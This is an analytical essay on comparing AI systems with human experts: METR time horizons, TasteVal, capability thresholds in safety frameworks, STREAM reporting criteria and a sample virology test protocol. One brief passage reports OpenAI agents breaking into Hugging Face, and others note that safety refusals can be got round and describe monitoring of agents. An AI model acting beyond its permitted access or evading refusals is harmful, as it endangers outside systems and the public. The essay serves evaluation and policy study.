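Suppose four people attempt a task. Two finish, in three and five hours, and two give up after eight. The geometric mean of the successful times is 3.9 hours, although half the people worked about twice that long without finishing. METR excluded failed attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. This choice is defensible, but it also excludes many of the people who would have needed the most time.

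The contractors' lack of background knowledge probably matters more to an employer. In one METR test, contractors new to a codebase took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers to do the same work. A horizon of 40 hours for a contractor might therefore correspond to two to eight hours for a maintainer. METR acknowledges this and compares its baseliners to new hires or freelancers.

Human data is weakest for long tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, 31 of which were at least eight hours long. It had measured human times for only five of those 31. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of tasks in the whole suite have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

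METR later checked how noisy the human data are. About 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, as far as METR can infer it, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. A task estimated at 12 hours could easily take a typical baseliner three hours or 48 hours.

Random errors like these can still inflate a model's measured time horizon, because the tasks with the longest listed times include many whose estimates are too high. A model that solves them gets credit for longer tasks than it has done. METR found that correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range of 0% to 60%.

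The fitted curve can also give odd results for models whose horizons are near the length of the suite's longest tasks. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Those few failures on short tasks had flattened the curve and pushed the 50% point towards longer tasks.

### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

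If every human time is too long by the same factor *k*, every horizon is also too long by *k*, because the formula uses only the ratio of *t* to *h*. Horizons of one, two and four hours might really be half an hour, one hour and two hours, but they still double each time. The error raises the line on METR's chart without changing its slope.

A forecaster can work out how much this matters. If the doubling time is *D*, the error makes any given milestone seem to arrive too early by

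*D* × log₂ *k*

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a twofold error in human completion times moves the forecast date by four months. Treating METR's contractor times as maintainer times would put those times off by a factor of 5 to 18 and move a forecast of when AI could do a week of a maintainer's work by roughly nine to 17 months. Such errors are worth correcting, but they are too small to move a forecast from 2028 to 2040.

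ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found the same pattern in METR's data. Counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two baseliners would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

An error that grows with task length is more serious for a forecast. Suppose METR's times are right for one-hour tasks but double the true time for 16-hour tasks. Suppose also that models' true horizon grows from one hour to 16 in 16 months, which is four doublings of four months each. METR would measure growth from one hour to 32, or five doublings of 3.2 months each. The forecaster would extend a line that is too steep, and the error would grow each year.

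METR argues that this hardly matters for the long-run trend, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. That is about 13 doublings, so one spurious doubling would change the growth rate by only 7% or 8%. The argument is convincing for 2019 to 2025 as a whole, but it is much weaker over a short period, as METR acknowledges. Most of the long tasks also lack measured human times.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes on the newer suite, and Opus 4.5 followed nine months later with 320 minutes. These two figures imply a doubling time of 3.7 months. If the figure for Opus 4.5 were twice too high, the doubling time would be 6.4 months, close to METR's long-run figure of seven. Most of the apparent acceleration between the two models could therefore come from a modest error in the human times for long tasks. Nobody has shown such an error, but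 five long tasks with measured human times are too few to rule it out.

ErnestScribbler points to another possible cause, which METR's public data is not enough to confirm or rule out. If better engineers did the harder tasks, those tasks would have looked shorter, and true growth would be faster than measured.

A change in the tasks can also alter the slope. METR re-estimated older models when it enlarged the suite in January.

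| Model | Horizon on the old suite | Horizon on the January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

In METR's new estimates, the older model's time horizon fell and the newer models' rose, so the trend became steeper. For models since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 to 131 days. METR notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals, and thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

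Even if human completion times were measured perfectly, equal steps on the chart wouldn't be equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people two minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally difficult for AI systems. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but a doubling time that holds on one part of the scale may not hold on another.

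The trend in METR's chart may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from the chart with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolations are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, OpenAI's internal horizon would trail the extrapolation by about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026, which would make the gap partly an error in the trend's growth rate. His comparison uses values predicted from a general capability index instead of METR's own measurements, so some of the gap may come from that prediction. The comparison is still a good reason not to read METR's hours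 as hours of a typical employee's work.

### Do people have a time horizon of 1.5 hours?

METR's baseliners fail many of the longer tasks. If their failures are counted the same way as an AI agent's, their 50% time horizon is only about 1.5 hours. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in August 2025, so one could say that AI overtook the human baseliners that summer.

METR rejects this reading, saying that the people often failed for irrelevant reasons and didn't have strong enough incentives to finish. A contractor who gives up on a ten-hour task because another job pays better might still have been able to do it. The 1.5-hour figure is therefore probably too low for well-paid engineers who are determined to succeed, though nobody knows by how much.

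Weak incentives would also affect the human times that METR uses. If slower people tend to give up, a task's length is estimated only from the faster people's times, and this probably happens more often on long tasks. If METR treats the failures as unimportant when it estimates human reliability, it can't also assume that leaving them out has no effect on the times.

The dispute also shows that a 50% horizon isn't a measure of human level. People don't succeed half the time at tasks of every length, so a model could be better than METR's baseliners at all lengths and still have a 50% horizon of a few hours. One proposed alternative is to find the longest task on which the model is still more reliable than people. In both fitted curves, the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. If the model's line has intercept *a* and slope −*b*,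 and the human line has intercept *a*ₕ and slope −*b*ₕ, they cross where

log *t* = (*a* − *a*ₕ) / (*b* − *b*ₕ)

For GPT-5, the crossing point was about 4.5 hours. For Opus 4.5, it was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, because the model's slope was almost equal to the human slope and the formula therefore divided by a number close to zero. If well-paid people would succeed about twice as often on the longest tasks, the crossing point for Opus 4.5 drops to 36 minutes.

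The idea behind this measure is sensible because it compares the model with people instead of an arbitrary 50% threshold. But the human data can't support it yet. METR would first need to pay people well enough to keep trying, and record how often they still fail.

### METR's position in November 2026

By May 2026, the January suite was nearly too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published new results on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

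METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, along with more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, it is near the top of the range Cotra gave in January.

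Results on the open-ended tasks were different. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at evaluation design. METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models were clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on open-ended tasks to remain hard to establish, because success is harder to check.

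### TasteVal: giving experts the same budget

METR's horizons measure whether a model can finish a task. Forecasts of how quickly AI could improve itself also depend on research taste, which includes choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, measures research taste on eight machine-learning tasks.

A researcher, either a person or a model, decides which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent writes the code and runs them. Every researcher gets the same agent, which doesn't know whether it is working for a human. Each researcher can use up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip within 120 hours of clock time. The test therefore compares how well researchers choose experiments, with much less influence from coding speed.

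The human baseline is unusually strong. The 24 experts had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours studying the relevant field before starting. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The scoring also favours the humans, because the baseline was the best human attempt at each task, while the models' results were averages over six runs.

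The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It was probably more efficient than the best expert on this kind of task, but the advantage could be small. There were only eight tasks, and results on individual tasks often differed by orders of magnitude.

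The humans and Opus 5.5 had equal computing budgets, but the average human attempt cost $9,123, including salary, compared with $282 for the model. The model might have done considerably better with the same amount of money.

The tasks may also make the models look better than they are, because people and models could see a reliable score after each experiment. When the researchers hid the scoring method from two models on four of the tasks, both models' multipliers fell by roughly half. The similar drops suggest an error in the level of the multipliers but give no evidence of one in the trend. The drops weren't statistically significant, and no experts tried the harder versions, so we don't know how the models compare with people under those conditions.

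### Two measures of the same progress

TasteVal's second measure, the performance multiplier, compares final scores without accounting for how much computing each side needed to reach them. The two measures lead to different conclusions about whether progress has accelerated.

| Measure | Doubling time before December 2025 | Doubling time since then |
|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | 14.0 months | 3.0 months |
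| Performance multiplier | 14.6 months | 14.6 months (one trend fits the whole period) |

Where extra computing brings small gains, a slight improvement in results can look like a large improvement in efficiency. Suppose an expert gets 95% of her final improvement in the first 10 hours and spends another 30 hours on the last 5%. A model that takes 40 hours to reach the 95% mark has a compute multiplier of 0.25, because the expert took 10. A later model that matches her final score in 40 hours has a multiplier of 1. Its multiplier is four times as high, but its improvement is only about 5% larger.

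The test for a change in the performance trend wasn't significant (*p* = 0.12), which doesn't prove that the trend stayed the same. Still, anyone who claims that research taste is accelerating should state which measure they used.

The choice matters because TasteVal's researchers put the faster trend into the AI Futures Model, a published forecast that simulates how soon AI might automate AI research and then reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They used TasteVal's recent rate, in which research taste doubles every 4.6 points on a general index of AI capability, instead of one forecaster's assumption that it doubles about every eight points.

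| Output of the forecast | With the original assumption | With TasteVal's recent trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that better research taste alone makes progress accelerate continually | 51% | 88% |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median date of superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |

TasteVal calls these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume that a trend measured over less than a year will continue, and that it applies to research on thousands of chips and to abilities the tests don't cover, such as choosing which problem to work on. METR found that models design poor evaluations, which is a reason to doubt that the trend applies to untested abilities. The results also depend on the period chosen. Before December 2025, research taste doubled only once every 15.7 points, and using that rate would have moved the forecast in the other direction.

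The human baseline matters less in a forecast of AI progress than in a claim that a model beats experts. If the best expert had been twice as efficient, Opus 5.5's multiplier would have been about 1.15, but the doubling time might have stayed much the same. This isn't guaranteed, because TasteVal compares older models with other models and then converts the results to human units. TasteVal warns that a different level of human skill can change the doubling time as well as the multipliers.

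### Forecast questions should name the interface

A forecast can also go wrong because its question doesn't specify the comparison. In 2016, AI Impacts, the research group that later published Korzekwa's analysis of AlphaStar, asked AI researchers when a program that saw only a video of the screen would beat the best human players at StarCraft II at least half the time. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2021.

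Korzekwa points out that AlphaStar's wins in December 2018 didn't settle the forecasting question, because AlphaStar received a list of units instead of a picture of the game. The answer would have been different if the question had allowed that kind of input.

| Wording of the question | Did AlphaStar's games up to January 2019 settle it? |
|---|---|
| A program beats a professional at StarCraft II | Yes |
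| A program that has to move a camera beats a professional | No, that version lost its live game |
| A program that sees only the screen beats top players at least half the time | No |

The actual question does not support the conclusion that the researchers were too cautious by at least two years, though anyone who remembered only "AI beats humans at StarCraft by 2021" would draw it.

Korzekwa made the opposite mistake in an informal survey in early 2019. Most of his respondents expected a program to beat the best humans "without any of the current caveats" within two years. People disagreed about which caveats mattered, so two respondents who gave the same date could have been predicting different things. He concluded that he hadn't worded the forecasting questions carefully enough to infer very much from the answers.

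Questions about time horizons need the same care. "Will GPT-5 have a time horizon above three hours?" would have resolved as no on METR's old task suite and yes on the new one. The scaffold can matter as well. On identical tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with METR's old evaluation software and 78 minutes with the new software. That difference is well within the margin of error, but METR found that o3 succeeded significantly more often with the old software.

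A better question would specify the source, the task suite, the scaffold, the success rate and what happens if METR changes the suite. It could also ask for a ratio instead of a number of hours: "By the end of 2027, will METR report a public model whose 50% time horizon is at least eight times that of GPT-6 Astra, with both models tested on the same tasks and with the same scaffold?" If the human times were all off by the same percentage, the error would cancel out of the ratio. A percentage error that grew with task length would remain, so resolving the question would still require timing people on the longest tasks.

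## Protocol and reporting standards for safety and policy decisions

A vague safety rule can lead a company to release a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one. Comparisons with human experts enter these decisions mainly through capability thresholds, which specify the capabilities at which a developer must add safeguards. AI companies set out their thresholds in safety frameworks and publish the test results in model reports, also called system cards, when they release a model.

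### Thresholds that refer to people

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop such weapons, so that a well-funded team would no longer have to recruit "one of a small number of world-leading specialists".

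OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the High thresholds. A model meets the one for AI research if its effect is comparable to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant".

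| Threshold | Human reference | What an evaluator still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, new weapons | One of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, in a world with no AI better than the best of 2023 | Who can stand in for specialists who won't take a test |
| Anthropic, AI research | All of its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Whether the cost includes checking the model's work |
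| OpenAI High, known weapons | A novice with the tools of 2021 | How to recreate the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI High, AI research | OpenAI's researchers as they worked in 2024, each with an extra engineer | How much an extra engineer would have added |
| OpenAI Critical, AI research | "A superhuman research-scientist agent" | Which scientists it has to beat, and at what |

The reference group can also change between versions of a policy. In March 2025, Anthropic had a separate threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research work. The current policy instead refers to the whole research staff, which is a much higher bar. But a doubling in the pace of AI progress that probably comes from automation also meets the threshold. In November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. So a company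 can cross such a threshold without showing that its models could replace its staff.

OpenAI's wording may change too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that nobody can measure the Critical threshold, and proposes halting development when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. That limit would be easier to check, but it would be much less precise than it appears, because most of METR's long tasks already lack measured human times and paying several engineers to spend two months on the same task would be very expensive.

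Company thresholds also matter to governments. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, company frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Tests for dangerous capabilities are a key part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, also run and publish their own tests.

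On 30 November, OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Enforcing such a limit would first require agreement on which people, tasks and conditions to use in the comparison.

### False alarm and false reassurance

A comparison can mislead a decision-maker by indicating that a model has a dangerous capability it lacks (a false alarm) or that it lacks one it has (false reassurance).

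The two errors rarely cost the same. Let *A* be the cost of a false alarm, *R* the cost of false reassurance, and *p* the probability, given the test results, that the model has the capability. If the safeguards work, adding them is cheaper on average when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

If false reassurance would be 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the company should act once the probability that the system has the capability exceeds 5%. A test result that leaves a 20% probability would then be a reason to add safeguards, even though "probably below expert level" would accurately summarize the result.

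OpenAI applied a rule of this kind in August 2026. After a few days of tests on its upcoming model Astra, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability at cyberattacks. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all the model's agentic use for risky actions. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead, which would have been part of the waste if the alarm had been false. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

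A model crosses this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The threshold doesn't mention human experts. It is easier to test than "superhuman", but people can still disagree about it. In July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) included a call for OpenAI to explain how the threshold works if such a break-in doesn't cross it.

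Where a threshold does depend on a human comparison, the choices described in earlier sections push towards one error or the other.

| Choice | Likely error | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Experts get poor pay or too little time | False alarm | The human score is too low |
| The model has seen the questions in training | False alarm | The model's score is too high |
| Evaluators use the answer key to pick the model's best attempt | False alarm | A real user has no answer key |
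| Only the best expert counts | False reassurance | A model can be dangerous without beating the best expert |
| The model gets weak prompts or no tools | False reassurance | A determined user would get more out of it |
| Refusals count as wrong answers | False reassurance | The model may know the answer, and someone may get past the refusal |

Limits that make a comparison fair can also make an AI system look safer than it is. If a model succeeds in one of every 50 break-in attempts and can make 500 attempts overnight, a comparison that allows it only one, to be fair to a human hacker, would probably miss the danger.

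Repeated attempts help a novice much less with biology, because she may be unable to tell which of 20 laboratory protocols is correct. A sample passage in *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes generating five answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest score. That gives an upper limit on what the model can do but overstates what the novice would get.

The most direct test for the weapons thresholds is an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without. These studies are slow and limited. For safety, participants may have to make a harmless substitute for the dangerous agent, and a study that lasts days can't show what someone might learn over months.

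A written test is better at ruling out a danger than at confirming one. If a model does badly on a test that is much easier than the real task, it probably can't do the real task either, provided the evaluators tried hard to raise its score. But scoring below experts isn't enough to rule out the danger, because a novice without access to a virologist could benefit from somewhat worse advice. STREAM's example therefore rules out a concerning capability only if the model scores below a group of novices.

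### What STREAM asks companies to report

STREAM is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. Its developers come from organisations including GovAI, METR and SecureBio, and they consulted 23 outside experts. The criteria cover

- how the test relates to a specific threat;
- how its designers built and graded it;
- how the evaluators got the best performance out of the model;
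- how the model did;
- how people or another reference point did;
- how the developer interpreted the results.

A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point if it gives only the required minimum, and nothing otherwise. Only information in the report counts, so a company can't rely on readers to look up a human score elsewhere.

Five criteria concern the human baseline or its absence.

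| Question | Minimum, for half a point | Also needed for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Who took the test? | Number of people, qualifications and fields | How the evaluators recruited them, and any likely bias |
| How did they do? | A suitable summary, such as the average score | The uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any differences from the AI's test |
| How did the evaluators get their best performance? | Time allowed and resources available | Pay or other incentives, time actually spent, and signs of poor motivation |
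| If there is no baseline, why not? | A brief reason | Supporting details, such as the estimated cost |
| If there is no baseline, what replaces it? | Another reference point | Why it is useful, and its main uncertainties |

STREAM describes two kinds of good reason for leaving out a human baseline. The baseline may be infeasible, for example because the law restricts who may see the questions, or uninformative, for example because weaker models have already far outscored the experts.

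A panel of experts can agree on a score that would worry them, preferably before the test. The developer of a less advanced model can instead compare it with a more capable one. But STREAM warns of a ratchet effect, where each model only has to look similar to the last, so models can gradually become dangerous without any single comparison causing alarm.

To help readers judge its conclusion, the developer should also state which results would have led it to a different one, and whether it registered this before the test. It should describe any serious disagreement among its staff and say how long they had to consider the results before release.

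STREAM grades the reporting of a test rather than the test itself. A company that compares its model with three undergraduates who had ten minutes and no reference books can get full marks for its human baseline if it discloses those conditions. The disclosure is still useful because it lets readers see how weak the baseline is, but nobody should treat a high STREAM score as a sign that a model is safe.

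### How model reports have scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM, which they helped develop, to grade spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, so each company could have improved its report a lot by copying the others. No report gave a sample question, fully explained how the evaluators had elicited the model's best performance, or concretely described the results that would have changed the conclusion.

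These scores probably overstate how well the industry as a whole reports, since Reed and colleagues chose some of the most detailed reports available. But the companies wrote those reports before STREAM existed. The grading also involved judgement, though the graders sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed over time, but three reports from 2025 can't show how companies report now.

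The Gemini report shows why a missing expert baseline matters. It compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how it compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests, and the differences on the other three were plausibly within the margin of error.

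Even that comparison is flawed. According to the chart's caption, Gemini had to pick one correct answer on the Virology Capabilities Test, while the experts had taken a harder version that required finding every correct answer. Gemini's lead on that test therefore looks larger than it should.

In its o3 report, OpenAI also used the easier version, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. This suggested that the newer model was no better at virology. SecureBio later measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1 on the harder version, so the easier version had hidden a real improvement. OpenAI can't be blamed for not using SecureBio's recommended format, because it came out after the report.

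In the same report, OpenAI announced that its Safety Advisory Group had found o3 below the High threshold for biology and chemistry. The harder version might not have changed that decision, but readers can't tell because the report didn't specify what result would have changed it.

### A protocol and a worked example

Suppose a company's framework requires stronger safeguards for any model whose advice on failed virology experiments is about as good as a working virologist's. The company could test a new model in ten steps.

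1. State the inference. Write down the conclusion and the decision that depends on it. Here the conclusion is that a novice could get advice from the model about as good as a virologist's. If the test supports it, the company will add the safeguards before release.
2. Name the population. The company recruits 36 virologists from at least ten institutions, all with doctorates and three years of recent laboratory work. None of them works for the company, and each gets problems from her own field.
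3. Fix the conditions. The test has 150 unpublished problems about harmless viruses. Both sides get the same instructions and may write up to 300 words.
4. Run two arms, as the persuasion researchers did when they tested their AI with and without limits on its speed. In the equalised arm, each side has 30 minutes, no outside sources and one attempt. In the as-used arm, each has an hour. The virologists use their normal references and a search engine without AI summaries. The model can search the web and write ten drafts, but it has to choose one itself.
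5. Match the effort put into elicitation. The virologists get $150 an hour, a bonus for high scores and two practice problems. Engineers spend 80 hours improving the model's prompts and tools on separate practice problems, and use a version that doesn't refuse.
6. Set the sample size by calculating the margin of error in advance.
7. Preregister the plan and the decision rule with an outside body.
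8. Blind the grading. Two other virologists mark each answer as acceptable or not, without knowing who wrote it.
9. Publish individual data. The company releases every mark for every participant and problem, but withholds names and the text of the problems.
10. Limit the claim to the people, task and conditions in the test.

Nobody knows how many hours of engineering equal a given bonus for a virologist, so the fifth step can't be exact. A practical rule is to keep working on each side until its practice scores stop rising, then report the time and money spent on both. Burnell and colleagues also recommend having an independent party audit the tasks and results, and measuring speed separately from correctness. The company could therefore publish response times separately from the scores.

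The sixth step needs two sample sizes, one for people and one for problems. Suppose each virologist answers ten problems in each arm and their scores have a standard deviation of 18 points. Suppose also that the gap between the model and the virologists varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 35 points. With *n* virologists and *m* problems, the 95% margin of error for the average gap is roughly

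1.96 × √(18²/*n* + 35²/*m*)

With 36 virologists and 150 problems, this is about 8 points. Doubling the number of virologists would reduce it only to 7, because the choice of problems would still cause as much uncertainty as before.

The company decides that advice up to 10 points worse than a virologist's would still be dangerous. It registers this rule for the as-used arm, where the gap is the model's score minus the virologists':

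- If the whole 95% interval lies below −10, the test rules the capability out.
- If the whole interval lies above −10, the test rules it in.
- If the interval includes −10, the result is unresolved, and the company adds the safeguards until it has better evidence.

The third line reflects the higher cost of false reassurance. Here are the invented results.

| Condition | Virologists | Model | Gap and 95% interval |
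|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised | 52% | 47% | −5 (−13 to +3) |
| As used, without refusals | 66% | 78% | +12 (+4 to +20) |
| As used, with refusals | 66% | 57% | −9 (−17 to −1) |

The second row shows that the model has the capability, so the company adds the safeguards. If it had published only the first row, readers might have concluded that the model was no better than a virologist and perhaps worse. That would have been a reasonable summary of the equalised test, but a bad basis for deciding whether to add safeguards.

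The first two rows together suggest that search, extra time or repeated drafts made the model much more useful. The company could test each one separately to see whether limiting it would reduce the risk.

The last row comes from the version for public release, which refused 40 of the 150 problems and got no marks for them. It seems worse than the virologists, although it has the same knowledge. Whether its score is relevant depends on how easily someone could get round the refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model answered 99% of safe biology prompts correctly but refused only 66% of high-risk ones. A company should therefore report results both with and without safeguards, and shouldn't assume that a refusal in a test means the public can't get the answer.

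The company can now claim only that, on 150 written problems, its model with web search gave acceptable advice 12 percentage points more often than 36 virologists who had an hour per problem and their usual references. The result doesn't show that a novice could carry out the advice in a laboratory. An uplift study would be the natural next step, and the safeguards should stay in place while it runs.

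### Cost, secrecy and release dates

This test would cost about $222,000, not counting bonuses, computing and the engineers' time. The virologists' time would cost $81,000. Writing the problems would add $90,000 if each takes four hours at the same hourly rate, and grading would add $51,000 if two graders each spend ten minutes on every answer.

Testing the next model would be much cheaper. The virologists' answers remain valid as long as the problems stay secret, so the company would pay mainly for grading 300 new answers, or about $15,000. The graders should also re-mark some of the old human answers without knowing which ones are old. Otherwise a change in the graders' strictness could look like a change in the model.

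Release schedules are a more serious obstacle than money. According to STREAM, some safety teams have had only a few hours or days to interpret results before a release. Companies can avoid much of the delay by collecting the human baseline before the model is finished. They can also keep a panel of experts under contract. If the results are still unclear by the planned date, the registered rule applies. OpenAI's decision on Astra shows that a company can act on preliminary results within days and finish the assessment later.

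Secrecy is sometimes necessary, because a detailed question about a pathogen could itself help an attacker. Companies may also want to protect the methods they use to get the best performance from a model. STREAM doesn't penalise a company for leaving out sensitive details if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and the model report includes a statement from that body.

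This is a sensible compromise, but readers have to trust the outside body, which may depend on the company for access. Clear rules help with this, and SecureBio's assessments follow published principles that build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The scheme has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. A similar arrangement could let outsiders check a human baseline without publishing the questions.

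Some improvements take very little effort. A company that uses an existing benchmark can copy the human score and the number of questions from the original publication, and state how its own version differs. This alone would have filled the main gap in the Gemini report.

When no suitable human score exists, a cheap minimum might look like this:

- one paragraph, deposited with an outside body before the test, stating the conclusion, the decision and the result that would change it;
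- 12 qualified experts, who each answer ten of 40 private problems under as-used conditions;
- two graders who don't know which answers come from the model;
- a page giving the experts' fields, pay, time and tools, the model's tools and number of attempts, every individual score, and the margin of error.

At the same rates, the experts would cost $18,000 and the grading $8,000, for a total of $26,000 if the problems already exist. The margin of error would be about 15 points. Under the rule in the worked example, the company could rule out the capability only if the model scored more than 25 points below the experts.

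A small test can therefore clear an obviously weak model, but it will leave many others unresolved. The developer would then have to add safeguards that might prove unnecessary, or pay for a larger test. This puts the burden of weak evidence on the developer, who can strengthen it, instead of on the public.
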